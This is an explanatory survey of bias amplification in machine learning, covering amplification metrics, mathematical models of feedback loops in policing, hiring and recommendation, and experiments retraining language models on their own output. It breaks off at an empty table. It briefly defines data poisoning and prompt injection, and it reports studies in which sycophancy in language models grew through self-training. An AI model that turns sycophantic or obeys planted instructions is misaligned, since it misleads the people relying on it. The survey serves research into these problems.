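# How manipulation and feedback loops amplify bias in learning systems, and how far this has been observed

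## What bias amplification is and how it is measured

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give outputs that are more biased than the data it learned from. A model that only copies the bias in its data does not amplify it. The usual way of measuring amplification goes back to a 2017 study of software that labels photographs, and researchers have since looked for it in hiring tools, recommendation systems and chatbots. The problem can grow beyond one faulty model if the model's outputs end up in the data from which it, or a later model, learns, or if people tamper with that data to make a system biased.

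### Terms

A bias is a systematic lean in a model's outputs towards or against a group, a view or an option, measured against a stated baseline. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of an opinion survey that reaches people only through their workplaces. The survey misses the unemployed, so its results lean away from the views of the whole population. A disparity is a narrower concept, the difference between groups in a model's error rate or decisions, as when a dictation program mishears one accent twice as often as another.

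One-step amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more biased than its training data. Suppose a school's essay-marking program learns from teachers who marked boys slightly too low, and then marks boys much too low. If the school retrains the program each year on the marks it gave the year before, and the bias grows each time, that is multi-round amplification. A retraining round is one cycle of using a model, collecting new data and training it again.

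In a feedback loop, a model's outputs affect the data from which it or its successor later learns. For example, a video site puts cookery clips at the top of the page, a visitor watches them because they are there, and the site records that the visitor likes cookery. Such a loop can enlarge a bias, but does not always do so. A runaway loop drives the model's estimate to an extreme, whatever the true difference is. The standard example is software that keeps sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

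"Hacking" here means deliberately manipulating what a system learns from, which doesn't require breaking into a computer. Data poisoning is adding or altering training data to change what a model learns, as when a spammer slips junk mail marked "safe" into the examples used to train a spam filter. Feedback manipulation is giving false or coordinated ratings, clicks or reports to a system that learns from them, as when a hotel owner pays for a hundred five-star reviews and the booking site moves the hotel up its list. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning separately from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a finished model reads. Prompt injection can change an answer without changing what the model has learned.

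### The first measure

The 2017 study is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to look at a photograph and name both the activity in it and the person doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, which for cooking and women is

bias = (cooking images with a woman) ÷ (cooking images with a woman or a man).

They computed the score once from the human labels in the training set and once from the model's predictions on new images of the same kind. Amplification is the second score minus the first. Women appeared in 67% of the cooking images in the training data, and the model put a woman in 84% of the cooking images it labelled, so the amplification is 84 − 67 = 17 percentage points. (What happens if a model then learns from its own labels is a separate question, which later experiments take up.)

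Cooking is the best-known example of bias amplification, but it is far from typical. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5.0 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. For a second model, which recognised objects, the average was 3.6 points. Amplification tended to be larger for activities with a strong gender imbalance in the data, averaging 7.2 points where one gender already made up over 70% of the images.

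### Why the measure changed

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, went back to the 2017 object predictions and found three faults in the score.

The score does not account for how common each group is. The photographs contained about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the images with an oven, so ovens counted as a "male" object, although 56% is well below men's share of the images overall. The model under-predicted men beside ovens, which exaggerated the real pattern, but the score showed a 10-point *reduction* in bias.

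The measure also counts only positive associations. Suppose 40 of 50 people in group A have an attribute and 10 of 50 in group B do. One model is correct for everyone in A but predicts that nobody in B has the attribute. Another is correct for everyone in B but predicts that everyone in A has it. Each makes ten errors, all in the direction of the stereotype, yet the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.033.

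The last fault is that the measure does not show which way the bias runs. The share of men among images labelled "keyboard" rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. That could happen because the model over-predicted keyboards in pictures of men, or because it over-predicted men in pictures of keyboards. It did the second, and it under-predicted keyboards in pictures of men, so the object detector was the wrong part to repair.

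Their replacement therefore reports two numbers. One runs from person to task:

P(model predicts keyboard, given a man) − P(keyboard is present, given a man).

The other direction runs from task to person, with the two roles exchanged. When a group and a task appear together in the data less often than expected by chance, the metric flips the sign, so under-predicting that pairing also counts as amplification. It then averages over all pairs of group and task.

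Wang and Russakovsky also found that nearly all of the average amplification in the 2017 object model came from one badly placed threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold for labelling someone a man until the overall share was correct, amplification on the old score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The model did produce the amplified outputs, but the effect was easy to remove.

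An amplification score also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in "he" or "she" for various occupations and scored the same outputs against different baselines. Amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 against an even split between the two pronouns, 0.037 against word counts in English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labour statistics, where the negative score means the model dampened the bias. A score of zero doesn't mean that a system is fair. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification because it reproduced the pattern in its data, but it still had a large racial disparity in false alarms (people rated high-risk who did not reoffend).

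How to measure bias amplification remains unsettled. Tokas (2024), in *DPA*, points out that some scores based on counting pairings fail on balanced datasets, where the groups start out equal, and proposes one based on predictability. Scores also vary between training runs, even when accuracy hardly changes. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave results without error bars, which makes small reported differences hard to trust.

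### What causes one-step amplification

The causes of bias amplification are hard to identify using photographs of people, because researchers don't control the bias in them. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) instead introduced a bias they could control. They took a standard set of small images, randomly split its categories into "positive" and "negative", and inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative. The inverted and normal images served as the two groups. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to whether an image was positive or negative.

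The models amplified this artificial bias at nearly every level between none and total. How much depended on several things:

- *Model size and regularisation.* Amplification followed a V shape. Very small models amplified a lot, medium ones least, and the largest somewhat more again. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, produced the same curve. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer may have to give up a little of one for the other.
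- *Amount of data.* Beyond a certain point more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets reduced it too, probably because the models never picked up the pattern in the first place.
- *Training time.* Amplification was strongest early on and mostly declined as the models learned to recognise the objects.

Much of this seems to happen because models first learn whatever is easiest to see, and inversion is easier to see than the difference between a lamp and a chair. Hall and colleagues tested this idea by swapping the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion while the object served as the group. The models then reduced the bias early in training. They also blended two pictures, one showing the group and one the class, and found that amplification appeared mainly when the group picture was more visible. This is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism, though only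 for yes-or-no image tasks with two groups.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the causes mathematically and defines amplification differently, using error rates. It takes the gap between the groups' errors when one model is trained on everybody, and divides it by the gap when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 means that pooling the data made the disparity worse. A model could amplify bias in this sense but not in the 2017 sense, or the reverse.

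They derived formulas for both gaps in ridge regression, a form of line-fitting with a regularisation penalty, and in a version of it that imitates a very simple neural network. The ratio can exceed 1 even when the two groups are the same size and no misleading clue links group to answer. In their cases, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified bias, and smaller models generally reduced it. Strong regularisation brought the ratio close to 1. Features that vary only within a minority group can raise that group's error at particular model sizes, and some of the gap can persist however large the model grows.

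Label noise, meaning wrong answers in the training data, can widen or narrow the gap between groups. The formulas of Subramonian and colleagues predict that unequal noise can widen it in large models trained on all groups together. But when they coloured handwritten digits red or green and corrupted 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones, a single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, because the cleaner red examples helped it with the green ones. Separate networks for each colour differed clearly in performance. Their theory covers only linear models, and they warn that real networks may amplify bias in other ways.

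### Language models and hiring

Modern language models are trained in two stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then uses selected examples and human preferences to teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Developers hope the second stage will also reduce bias.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between pairs of invented candidates. The CVs differed in qualifications, and each had a short block stating the candidate's gender and race and whether they had a disability. The team could directly compare ten of the post-trained models with their versions from before post-training.

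Before post-training, the demographic effects were small. Other things equal, being a woman raised a candidate's odds of selection by about 2.6%, being Black raised them by 1.9%, and having a disability lowered them by 3.4%. After post-training, these effects were roughly +13%, +10% and −8%. On the logarithmic scale that Wang and colleagues use, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 396% and 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%.

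Those percentages are large partly because the starting values were near zero. The weight on every qualification rose as well, by 235% to 352%. The models chose nearly at random before post-training and responded to all the information they were given afterwards. When the published coefficients are converted into years of education, being a woman was worth about 1.2 years before post-training and 1.3 after, while the disability penalty fell from about 1.6 years to 0.9. The effect of demographics on who gets picked did grow, which is what matters to a candidate, but it is less clear that post-training made the models give demographics more weight relative to merit.

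Still, in this result amplification did not always push in the historical direction. In field experiments with human employers, Black applicants get 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants get 41% fewer than others, and women get 4% more than men. Compared with those employers, the post-trained models reversed the racial bias, shrank the disability penalty and enlarged the advantage for women. The same outputs can therefore count as amplified or reduced bias, depending on whether they are compared with the earlier model or with people. Real CVs seldom state race or disability so plainly, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to actual hiring.

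### Five kinds of feedback loop

Everything so far concerns a single round of training. Once a system is in use, its decisions can change the data it receives next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) groups these effects by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | A voice assistant mishears non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
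| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the records show about the person | A bank grants a loan, and repaying it raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model was predicting | A bank charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default likelier |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer finds out how good candidates are only if it hires them |

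Several types of feedback loop can run at once, and lending can involve all five. Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as amplify it. In a simulated recommendation system, a sampling loop cut one group from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In the same simulation, the system had underestimated one group's interest in a video, and a feature loop removed this bias by using new clicks to correct the estimate.

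People may also respond strategically to a system, for instance by opening extra credit lines to improve a score. Pagan and colleagues call these loops adversarial. They treat data poisoning separately because a poisoner interferes from outside, but they note that poisoning alters the same training data as the model loop does. The two routes to amplification could therefore combine, with a loop picking up what an attacker put in and carrying it into later rounds.

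### Four questions for any study

Bias, feedback loops and amplification each need their own evidence, because a learning system can be biased without having a feedback loop, and can have a loop that doesn't amplify its bias. Four questions distinguish the three.

1. Are the outputs more biased than the baseline? This needs a stated baseline, and the answer can change with it.
2. Does the gap grow over rounds? One measurement cannot show this, however large the bias it finds.
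3. Would the gap have grown without the loop? The population or the market may have changed in the meantime, so a study needs a comparison in which the outputs do not feed back.
4. If someone interfered, did the loop enlarge what they put in? A thousand fake ratings that distort a ranking by a thousand ratings' worth are manipulation. They become amplification only if the system's later learning adds to the distortion.

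## Mathematical models: when a feedback loop enlarges a bias and when it shrinks it

In a mathematical model, a researcher can switch a feedback loop on or off and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in a working police force or bank. Researchers can therefore use models to prove that a loop can amplify a bias and to state the conditions under which it does, but not to prove that any real system meets those conditions. In several of the best-known models, the outcome depends on whether the system keeps receiving information about the people or places it neglects.

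### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled it with an urn, a device from probability theory in which coloured balls stand for the records. Their town has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. The urn starts with n_A balls for area A and n_B for area B, one for each crime on record. Every day has three steps:

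1. The software picks a ball at random, sends the officer to that ball's area and puts the ball back.
2. The officer comes across a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

Police record crime only in the area they patrol. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of the crime.

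Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. The urn changes only on days when the officer finds something, and on those days the chance that the new ball belongs to A is simply A's current share of the urn. Over time the share settles down, but the value it settles at is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), whose density at a share x is proportional to

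x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1).

The distribution of A's long-run share depends on the starting records, not on the crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will probably end up within ten points of 60%, and further patrolling under this rule will not reveal that the areas have equal crime. On average, the share stays where it began, so the loop in this model preserves a bias without amplifying it. An officer who chose the area each day by tossing a coin would soon find that the two had equal crime.

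Now let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. If A currently gets a share x of the patrols, its expected share of the new records is

0.10x ÷ (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

When patrols are evenly split, A supplies 47.6% of the new records, which is its true share of the crime. But these records pull A's share of patrols below half. Once A gets 47.6% of the patrols, it supplies only 45.2% of the new records, which pulls its share of patrols down again. A's share of new records is smaller than its share of patrols, x, for every x between 0 and 1, so its share of patrols keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B, so a difference of one percentage point between the areas is enough to start a runaway loop.

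The process can be extremely slow, however. The same equations imply that, from an equal start, B's records would have to grow about 86-fold before A's share of patrols fell to 40%, and about 31-billion-fold before it fell to 10%. The process speeds up if the software forgets old records, because the stock of old balls stops growing and each new ball changes the mix more. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing after every round, and crime rates were based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The neighbourhood with the most past records was paired with the runner-up and should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share headed towards 100%. They report similar results without forgetting, for areas whose rates differ by much more than the 10% and 11% in the earlier example.

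### Adding reports from residents

Police also hear about crime from residents, whose calls come in wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight of incidents that officers discover and w_r the weight of incidents that residents report, with the two adding up to 1. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds follow the true crime rates, here written c_A and c_B. A's share of patrols then settles where its share of the new records equals its current share x:

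x = (w_d·c_A·x + w_r·c_A) ÷ (w_d·c_A·x + w_d·c_B·(1 − x) + w_r·(c_A + c_B)).

The solution is

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − κs ).

Here s is A's true share of the crime, c_A ÷ (c_A + c_B), and κ compares the weight of residents' reports with the extra crime that patrols discover in B:

κ = w_r(c_A + c_B) ÷ w_d(c_B − c_A).

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is 21 and x* is 11 − √111, or 46.4%. Other weights give very different results:

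| Weight of discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (its true share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Even a small number of reports keeps area A from losing all its patrols, and with equal weights the loop lowers its share by only about one percentage point. Ensign and colleagues stress that the distortion never fully disappears, and that it matters most when crime rates differ, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. For Oakland's busiest neighbourhood and another with few past records, the formula with equal weights amplifies the difference but stays far from a runaway loop, giving the busier one 65.9% of patrols instead of the correct 61.0%.

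These figures depend on residents reporting crime at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and skewed reports would add their own bias. The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter crime, records should fall in the places officers visit most, which would counteract the feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of this kind, in which incidents decrease with inspection and increase at uninspected sites.

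### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' correction gives a discovered crime less weight the more likely a patrol was to be there. After a discovery, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if this ball's colour differs from the first's. If A gets 90% of the patrols, this discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

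The reason it works is easy to see from the daily chances of adding a record:

- for A: x × c_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × c_B × x

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so records build up in proportion to the true crime rates, however patrols are currently divided. With rates of 10% and 11%, A's share settles at 47.6%. Survey statisticians similarly give more weight to people their sampling method was unlikely to reach. Residents' reports do not depend on patrols, so they need no discount, but reports from the unvisited area must also be counted in full.

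The correction filters the data before they reach the software, so it can work with a program whose inner workings are secret. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, PredPol's forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio. With the filter, they fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio. The test shows that the correction works on simulated crimes, but real patrol data may differ. The filter also removes only the distortion that comes from patrols, so a false record that someone adds to the data can still mislead the software.

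### When badly served users leave

A neglected area drops out of the police records because no officer goes there. Users can also drop out of a product's data by giving up on it, as the non-native speakers did with the voice assistant. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this sampling loop. For each group they assume

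users next round = users now × r(L) + newcomers.

L is the group's average loss, which measures how wrong the model is on that group's data. r(L) is the fraction of users who stay, and it falls as the loss rises. In every round the developer trains the model to minimise the average loss over all current users, so larger groups have more weight in that average.

In one of their examples, everyone in one group has the value −1 and everyone in the other has +1. The model represents them all with a single number, and each person's loss is the squared distance between their value and that number. If the groups are equally large, the best number is 0, which gives both a loss of 1. The fraction of a group that stays is r(L) = e^(−L), where L is the group's loss, so 37% of each group stay. If the +1 group becomes slightly larger, the model's number moves towards +1. That group's loss falls, more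 of its members stay, and the number moves further. Near the even split, a small difference in size grows by about 10% per round, and the model ends up representing only one group, determined by chance alone.

The difference can also shrink under the same equations. If people leave faster, with r(L) = e^(−2L), only 14% stay. Most users in any round are then newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups, so a small difference shrinks by about a third per round.

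For any number of groups k that start out with equal sizes and losses, Hashimoto and colleagues show that the fair start is unstable if

M > k(1 − r) ÷ |r′|.

M is how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses, 1 − r is the fraction of users who leave each round, and |r′| is how sharply staying depends on loss. In the first example, M is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, rising to 6.4 when users leave faster. M is large when the groups need different things and the model is too simple to provide both. If one model can serve everybody, M is zero and a change in the mix does no harm.

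Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over a range of possible reweightings of the data. In practice, the developer picks a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and minimises the square of the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. Training then concentrates on the people the model serves worst. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only how small the smallest group might be. In a simulated classification task, accuracy for the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs with ordinary training, but stayed at about 80% with robust training.

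Hashimoto and colleagues also tested part of the loop on people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 1,000 participants retyped tweets with an autocomplete system and said whether they would keep using it. The systems had learned from different mixtures of African-American and Standard American English. By the team's estimates, robust training raised the share of minority-dialect users who would stay from 70% to 85% and left the majority slightly worse off. The participants typed whichever dialect they were assigned, and the team calculated the later rounds from the participants' answers. The experiment therefore supports the link between good service and users staying, but the team did not observe the loop itself.

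Robust training could make manipulation easier. It gives extra weight to examples with high losses in order to protect a neglected minority, but an attacker's fake examples also tend to have high losses, so they may receive that weight instead. Hashimoto and colleagues leave this problem open, and they advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions.

### When repeated retraining settles

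Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when repeated retraining comes to rest. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about, as with the bank that charges "risky" borrowers more interest. Their theorem uses five symbols:

- θ stands for the numbers that define a model.
- D(θ) is the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use.
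- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the world responds. If θ changes by some amount, the data shift by at most ε times that amount. (The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another.)
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When it is high, the loss rises steeply as a model moves away from its best setting, so the data pin the model down firmly.
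- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

In each retraining round, the developer finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a round multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, for example, every round at least halves the distance to the stable model.

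Repeated retraining can converge and still enlarge a difference between groups. In one of their examples, X is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, the chance of success is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The term μX represents the real difference between the groups, and εθX is the prediction's effect on the outcome. Retraining changes θ to μ + εθ. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Without any predictions, the groups would succeed 60% and 40% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Deploying a model trained on this gap widens it to 26 points, and deploying the next model widens it to 27.8. With further retraining, the gap approaches 28.6 points, where θ = μ/(1 − ε).

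If ε is negative, people act against the forecast, as drivers do when they avoid a road because of a predicted jam. With ε = −0.3, the gap shrinks to 15.4 points. If the groups do not really differ (μ = 0), a model that starts out biased loses its bias. With ε = 0.3, each round leaves only 30% of it. The urn with equal crime rates never loses its starting bias. Unlike the urn, Perdomo and colleagues' example uses only new outcomes from both groups in each round.

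A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. In the same example, a developer who minimised the error after deployment would choose θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. The real gap would then widen to 35 points, because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. Aiming for accuracy can therefore increase a disparity even when the developer takes the loop into account. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also constructs a case in which the stable model has the highest error of any available model.

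Data that do not react to the model help retraining settle. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the data is independent of the model in every round, the limit on ε rises from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). When half the data are independent, the world can respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. Residents' reports similarly help steady the urn.

Above the limit, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model jumps between 1 and 0 forever. They also show that convergence can fail if the loss lacks a minimum curvature, however weakly the data respond to the model. The losses used to train large neural networks generally lack it, so the theorem does not guarantee that those systems converge, although other theory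 bounds the amplification when models retrain on their own output. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, so it does not cover the urn, where old records keep their influence.

### Hiring committees that favour people like themselves

The people whom an employer hires may later choose their colleagues. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, modelled how this plays out under affinity bias, the tendency to prefer people similar to oneself. Their model is a bandit, a standard model of repeated choice in which the chooser learns only about the option it picks. Each option is a group of candidates with the same traits, such as a skill set, and the committee sees

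perceived value = true value × f(the group's share of the committee),

where f never falls as the share grows. Take the simplest case, in which f is the share itself, and two groups with true values of 0.4 and 0.6. Once the weaker group holds more than 60% of the committee, it looks better than the stronger one. It then gets more of the new posts and looks better still.

Common learning algorithms can get stuck this way. Faw and colleagues prove that with UCB, which picks the option with the highest plausible value, the value lost through poor choices can keep growing in proportion to the number of hires. In their simulations of 20,000 hires, UCB and two other algorithms sometimes chose the weaker group more often, even when the starting committee favoured the stronger one. An employer who knew f exactly could remove the bias by dividing the perceived value by f, but for a group with 1% of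 the committee this would multiply the variance of the noise by 10,000.

A simple policy does much better. The employer hires from each group in turn, the same number of times, and then compares the groups' average feedback. It drops any group that trails the best by more than a set margin, halves the margin and repeats the process with the remaining groups. Taking turns keeps these groups' shares of the committee nearly equal, so the bias affects them about equally and the comparison is fair. For a wide range of functions f, Faw and colleagues prove that the policy's total loss is close to the lowest that any reliable policy can achieve, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of groups. This holds even if the employer using the other policy knows the bias exactly.

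The proof requires a long run of hires, whose length the employer knows in advance, and a committee that nobody leaves. It also assumes that some groups are better than others, and the policy eventually stops hiring from the worse ones. That assumption may be reasonable for groups defined by skill set, but Faw and colleagues call it problematic for groups defined by sensitive attributes. A policy for finding the best group also does not guarantee equal treatment.

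### An early bias that corrects itself

When an employer learns only about the people it hires, a candidate's early advantage does not always last. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) show in *Early-Career Discrimination* that this depends on whether the job mainly reveals successes or failures. Suppose an employer has one post and two candidates. It thinks the first is 51% likely to be highly productive and the second 50%, so it hires the first.

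In sales, a rare big success reveals that a worker is talented, and every week without one lowers the employer's estimate of the probability that the worker is talented. If talented workers have one such success a year on average, the estimate for the first candidate, who is hired, falls from 51% to the second candidate's 50% in about two weeks. From then on the employer treats the two candidates equally. The chance that the first candidate has a success before then is only about 2%. The closer the two estimates are at the start, the sooner the first candidate's advantage disappears.

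An airline pilot's employer learns from rare failures instead. Each week without one raises the employer's estimate of the pilot it hired, and the second candidate gets a chance only if the first is unsuited to the job and makes a serious mistake. The second candidate therefore has at least a 51% chance of never flying, although the employer rated the two almost the same at first.

When a job reveals both successes and failures, the outcome depends on which come faster. Bardhi and colleagues find the same contrast in large labour markets, and when a single success or failure is not conclusive. In jobs that reveal failures, the gap widens as posts become scarcer, and flexible wages do not close it. The model predicts that a small early bias should leave larger lasting differences in earnings among pilots and surgeons who perform routine operations than among salespeople and entertainers. Researchers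 could check this against career records.

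## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Researchers can also run feedback loops on real neural networks by retraining a model on its own output and measuring the bias after each round. The broadest recent test is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. The researchers gave language models a trait such as sycophancy and retrained them on their own writing. The trait usually faded or stayed the same. It grew reliably only when each round started from the previous round's model and trained it to prefer its own answers. In other experiments, gender and political biases have grown, so the result depends heavily on how the loop is set up. Most of the ideas needed to explain why the setup matters come from a 2023 experiment.

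### A limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, considered a website where people tag some photographs and software tags the rest. A developer trains a first model on examples that people have labelled. Each retraining round then has three steps:

1. People label m new examples.
2. The current model labels k more.
3. The developer adds both batches to all the earlier data and trains a new model on the total.

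The photographs always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift.

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women working in hospitals, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two. A model trained to make as few errors as possible will label every new picture "nurse". If these newly labelled pictures are added to the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" will have risen from 67% to 83% by the time the dataset has doubled in size. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" keeps the share at 67%, but its labels are right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first model.

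Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if its models have nearly the same bias as the data they learn from, whatever the labels in that data. The faithfulness error, δ, is the most that the two can differ, so it is a cap on one-step amplification. If δ does not grow as the data accumulate, they prove that the model's bias never moves further from that of the human labels than

(m + k)/m × δ.

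The formula gives the model's extra bias when the loop is in balance. Let a be the extra bias in the accumulated data, compared with human labels. The model adds up to δ, so its labels have an extra bias of up to a + δ. Human labels have none, so the average for a new batch of m human labels and k model labels is at most k(a + δ)/(m + k). At this maximum, the data stop drifting when the average equals a, which happens at a = kδ/m. Adding the model's δ to this gives the formula.

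The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. There is no limit if none of the new labels come from humans.

δ is small for a model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned, but it can be large for one that always picks the most likely label, as with the nurses. Some image classifiers always pick the most likely label and still behave as if they were picking at random in those proportions. These networks fit their training data exactly, including the occasional "doctor" among similar pictures of nurses, so they label some of the new pictures "doctor" too. Researchers have observed this pattern, and Taori and Hashimoto treat it as a conjecture in their theory.

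### Three tests of the limit

Taori and Hashimoto first tried the loop on small computer-generated pictures, half of which showed dogs. They began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 per round. Over about 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both increases were within the limit. Meanwhile, accuracy improved because the model had more data, so a developer might well accept this much drift.

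Gender labels moved further. This experiment used the photographs behind the 2017 finding about cooking. In activities where most of the people were women, women made up 70% of the people by the human labels and 90% by the first model's. After 16 rounds, the figure reached 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. In activities where most of the people were men, the labels drifted towards men. The theory gave no useful limit here, because δ was about 20 points and even 2δ would take the 70% past 100%. Most of the amplification came before the loop started, as the first model added 20 points and the 16 rounds of feedback added another five or seven.

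The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to finish sentences from the web. It compared two ways of choosing words. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole, while nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. The model generated 80% of the new text in each round.

The team counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Human continuations averaged 0.1. With beam search, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in about a dozen rounds, faster than a round-by-round version of the limit allows, while with sampling it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxic language appeared in 23% of the human continuations but in 14.5% of those by the first models. Retraining with sampling left the rate at 14.5%, while retraining with beam search lowered it to 11.5%. Few people would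 object to this drop, but it formally counts as amplification too, because the output moved further from the human text.

Since networks that fit their training data exactly tend to behave like samplers, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted GPT-2 by training it for five times as many steps. With beam search, this reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text's coherence score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and the rate at which the model reproduced memorised text rose from 11% to 25%, which is a serious drawback if the training data contain private information.

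### Newer language models

Roe and colleagues first trained a model from the Qwen3 or Llama 3 family on a small set of examples showing one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, cynicism about human nature or pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares. The model then answered questions or wrote documents, and they trained the next model on this output. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait out of 100. They counted a rise of at least 15 points, in the fourth round or later, as amplification.

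Amplification was rare when each round started again from the original model. With documents, it occurred in 12 of 270 runs. With chat answers, small changes could prevent it. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but almost disappeared when it learned from 26. Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random numbers used after the first model. Optimism grew again in none of ten repeats, and sycophancy in five of ten. Growth also tended to ruin the model, and one of the most "optimistic" models ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis.

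The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. When each round continued from the latest model, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The models mostly remained coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The latest model's answer was always preferred, so the experiment tests what happens if feedback is assumed to push in one direction.

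Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found more growth when they studied gender bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the latest version of the model wrote new biographies and was then trained on them. In one run, it completed real biographies from their openings, writing roughly half of each text. In the other, it was given three real examples and wrote a whole biography.

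After each round, the model had to match human-written biographies to the right professions. The gender gap in the table summarises how much its success rate differed between men and women in the same profession. General knowledge is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, real openings | General knowledge, real openings | Gender gap, whole texts | General knowledge, whole texts |
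|---|---|---|---|---|
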